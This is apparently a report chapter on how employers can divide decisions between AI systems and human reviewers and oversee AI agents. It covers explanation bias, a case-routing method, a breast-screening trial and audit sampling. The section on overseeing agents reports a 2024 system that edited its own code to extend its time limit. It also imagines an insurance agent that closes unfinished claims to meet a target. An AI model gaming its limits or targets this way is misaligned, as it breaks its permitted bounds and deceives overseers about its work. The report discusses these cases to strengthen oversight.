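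An AI's reasons can mislead reviewers more than its scores. In a 2021 study, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. A fluent paragraph about why an insurance claim fails may reassure the reviewer without giving her anything to verify, but she can check a reason that quotes the policy clause and the date of the leak. An employer should test explanations on drafts with known errors, and keep them only if reviewers catch more errors with them than without.

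Involving workers before launch could improve both the tool and their trust in it. A reviewer who tested the insurer's system before it refused anyone's claim might have discovered that it misread photographed invoices. INFORMS recommends involving employees in choosing and developing AI, but did not test the effect. In the classic experiment on participation, at an American pyjama factory in the 1940s, Lester Coch and John French found that workers who helped plan changes to their jobs recovered their output faster and were less likely to quit. A later experiment at a Norwegian factory found no such gain in output. Neither experiment shows whether people who help design an AI system check it more carefully, and they might trust it too much because it is partly theirs.

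### Dividing cases between AI and people

An employer can let the AI decide some cases alone and give people the rest, instead of having a person review every output. Agarwal and colleagues at MIT and Wharton developed a sufficient-statistic method that helps decide which cases go to the AI and which go to people. In their experiment, the AI estimated the probability x that a statement was true. If the AI decides alone, it calls the statement true when x is above 50 percent and false otherwise, so its chance of being right is the larger of x and 1 − x.

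The researchers then measured V(x), the share of statements that people classify correctly when they see the AI's estimate x. This one curve is the "sufficient statistic". It already reflects how hard people work, how much they trust the AI and how well they combine its estimate with their own knowledge, so the employer does not have to measure each of these separately. The best rule is to give a case to a person when

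V(x) > max(x, 1 − x),

and to the AI otherwise.

| AI's estimate that the statement is true | AI alone is right | A person who sees the estimate is right | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% | AI |
| 57% | 57% | 64% | Person |
| 81% | 81% | 79% | AI |

The shape of the curve also shows that hiding information from people to keep them working would make them less accurate. Suppose one statement has an estimate of 24 percent and another has 81 percent. People who see both estimates are right 76 percent of the time on average. If they learned only that the two average about 52 percent, they would be right about 63 percent of the time. People worked less when the AI was confident, but the information it gave them improved their accuracy more than the lost effort reduced it.

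In the first stage, 1,501 Americans each judged 30 statements from Wikipedia, and the researchers derived the curve from these judgments. They used it to predict how well five arrangements would work, then tested all five with about 2,000 new participants. Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result.

| Arrangement | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| People decide without the AI's estimates | 68.9% |
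| People decide and see the AI's estimates | 72.3% |
| People decide and see only one of three levels | 72.5% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without its estimates | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest and see its estimates | 74.9% |

The figure for the AI alone was calculated, not tested as one of the five arrangements. Dividing the cases was the most accurate approach. When the estimates were shown, it also cut people's average time across all statements from about 45 seconds per statement to 20.

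The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. Agarwal and colleagues later used the same curve to predict results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger 2026 model, with internet access. People would decide 14 percent of statements instead of 46 percent, and total accuracy would be 86.7 percent, versus 86.4 percent for the AI alone. If people decided every case after seeing the AI's estimate, accuracy would drop to 83 percent. Requiring humans to make every decision could therefore do more harm as AI improves. Even the 14 percent may overstate the role people should have, because 12 of 20 sampled apparent errors by Sol came from wrong or ambiguous answers in the database.

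The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the estimate they see. This was nearly true in the experiment, although statements that the AI found easy were also slightly easier for people. V(x) also depends on incentives, which is a bigger problem for an employer. Participants earned 35 cents and a better chance of winning $20 for each correct answer. V(x) would be different for a reviewer who faces blame for overrides or is rushing to reach 200 claims. The insurer would have to measure V(x) with its own staff under its own pay and targets, and repeat the measurement whenever either changed.

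The radiology experiment also supports dividing the work. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that most cases should go to either the radiologist alone or the AI alone, because radiologists combined the AI's assessments with their own poorly. Better training could change this. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, said in a statement from RSNA (2025), the North American radiology society, "We're stuck between distrust and dependence." He and the cardiologist Eric Topol called for a clear separation of roles in a July 2025 editorial.

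MASAI, a Swedish breast cancer screening trial of about 106,000 women, tested a more cautious version. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the software sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two. Radiologists in this group did 44 percent fewer readings and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system. Later results showed that cancers appearing between screenings were no more common in the AI group. These results are unusually good evidence because they include cancers that the screening missed. But the radiologists also saw the software's marks on the images, so the division of work may not explain the whole improvement.

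An insurer that lets AI decide the claims it is confident about still needs to examine some of those decisions. If the system decides 1,000 claims a day alone and 2 percent are wrong, a random audit of 50 will find about one error a day, assuming the auditor recognizes it. The audit catches too few errors to protect most of the affected customers, but enough to reveal within a few weeks that the error rate has doubled.

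### Overseeing agents

Dividing work between people and AI agents is harder because agents choose and carry out many steps before producing a result. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on research tasks. They argue that a person "in the loop" can oversee an agent effectively only if that person knows what the agent can do, sees what it is doing, can control it and has time to intervene before a mistake spreads.

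A result can look correct even when the method behind it is bad. In 2024, Sakana AI tested a system that ran scientific experiments under a time limit. When experiments took too long, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. An insurance agent told to close every claim within five days might similarly close unfinished files and reopen them the next morning. A reviewer who saw only the daily totals would think the agent was doing well.

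Passi and Singh describe three ways to catch such problems. Users can set limits and permissions before the agent starts, watch it while it works, or reconstruct what it did afterwards. But limits cannot cover every shortcut, watching every step uses up much of the time the agent saves, and an audit may come after the money has gone. They advise employers to give overseers time, training, authority, access to the agent's records and a clear procedure for reporting failures, without which overseers mainly serve to take the blame.

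They also warn that a reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent. This is an argument, not a measurement of how the laboratory's staff behaved over time, but it fits the checking condition. Adding approval requests may not help, because if the insurer's agent makes 100 a day and 99 are harmless, the reviewer has little reason to read each one.

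The insurer could instead let the agent gather documents freely and ask for approval only before it pays a large claim or sends a refusal. The reviewer would then get fewer but more important requests and have more time for each. To check whether she reads them, the insurer could add sentinel tasks, such as a proposed payment to the wrong account.
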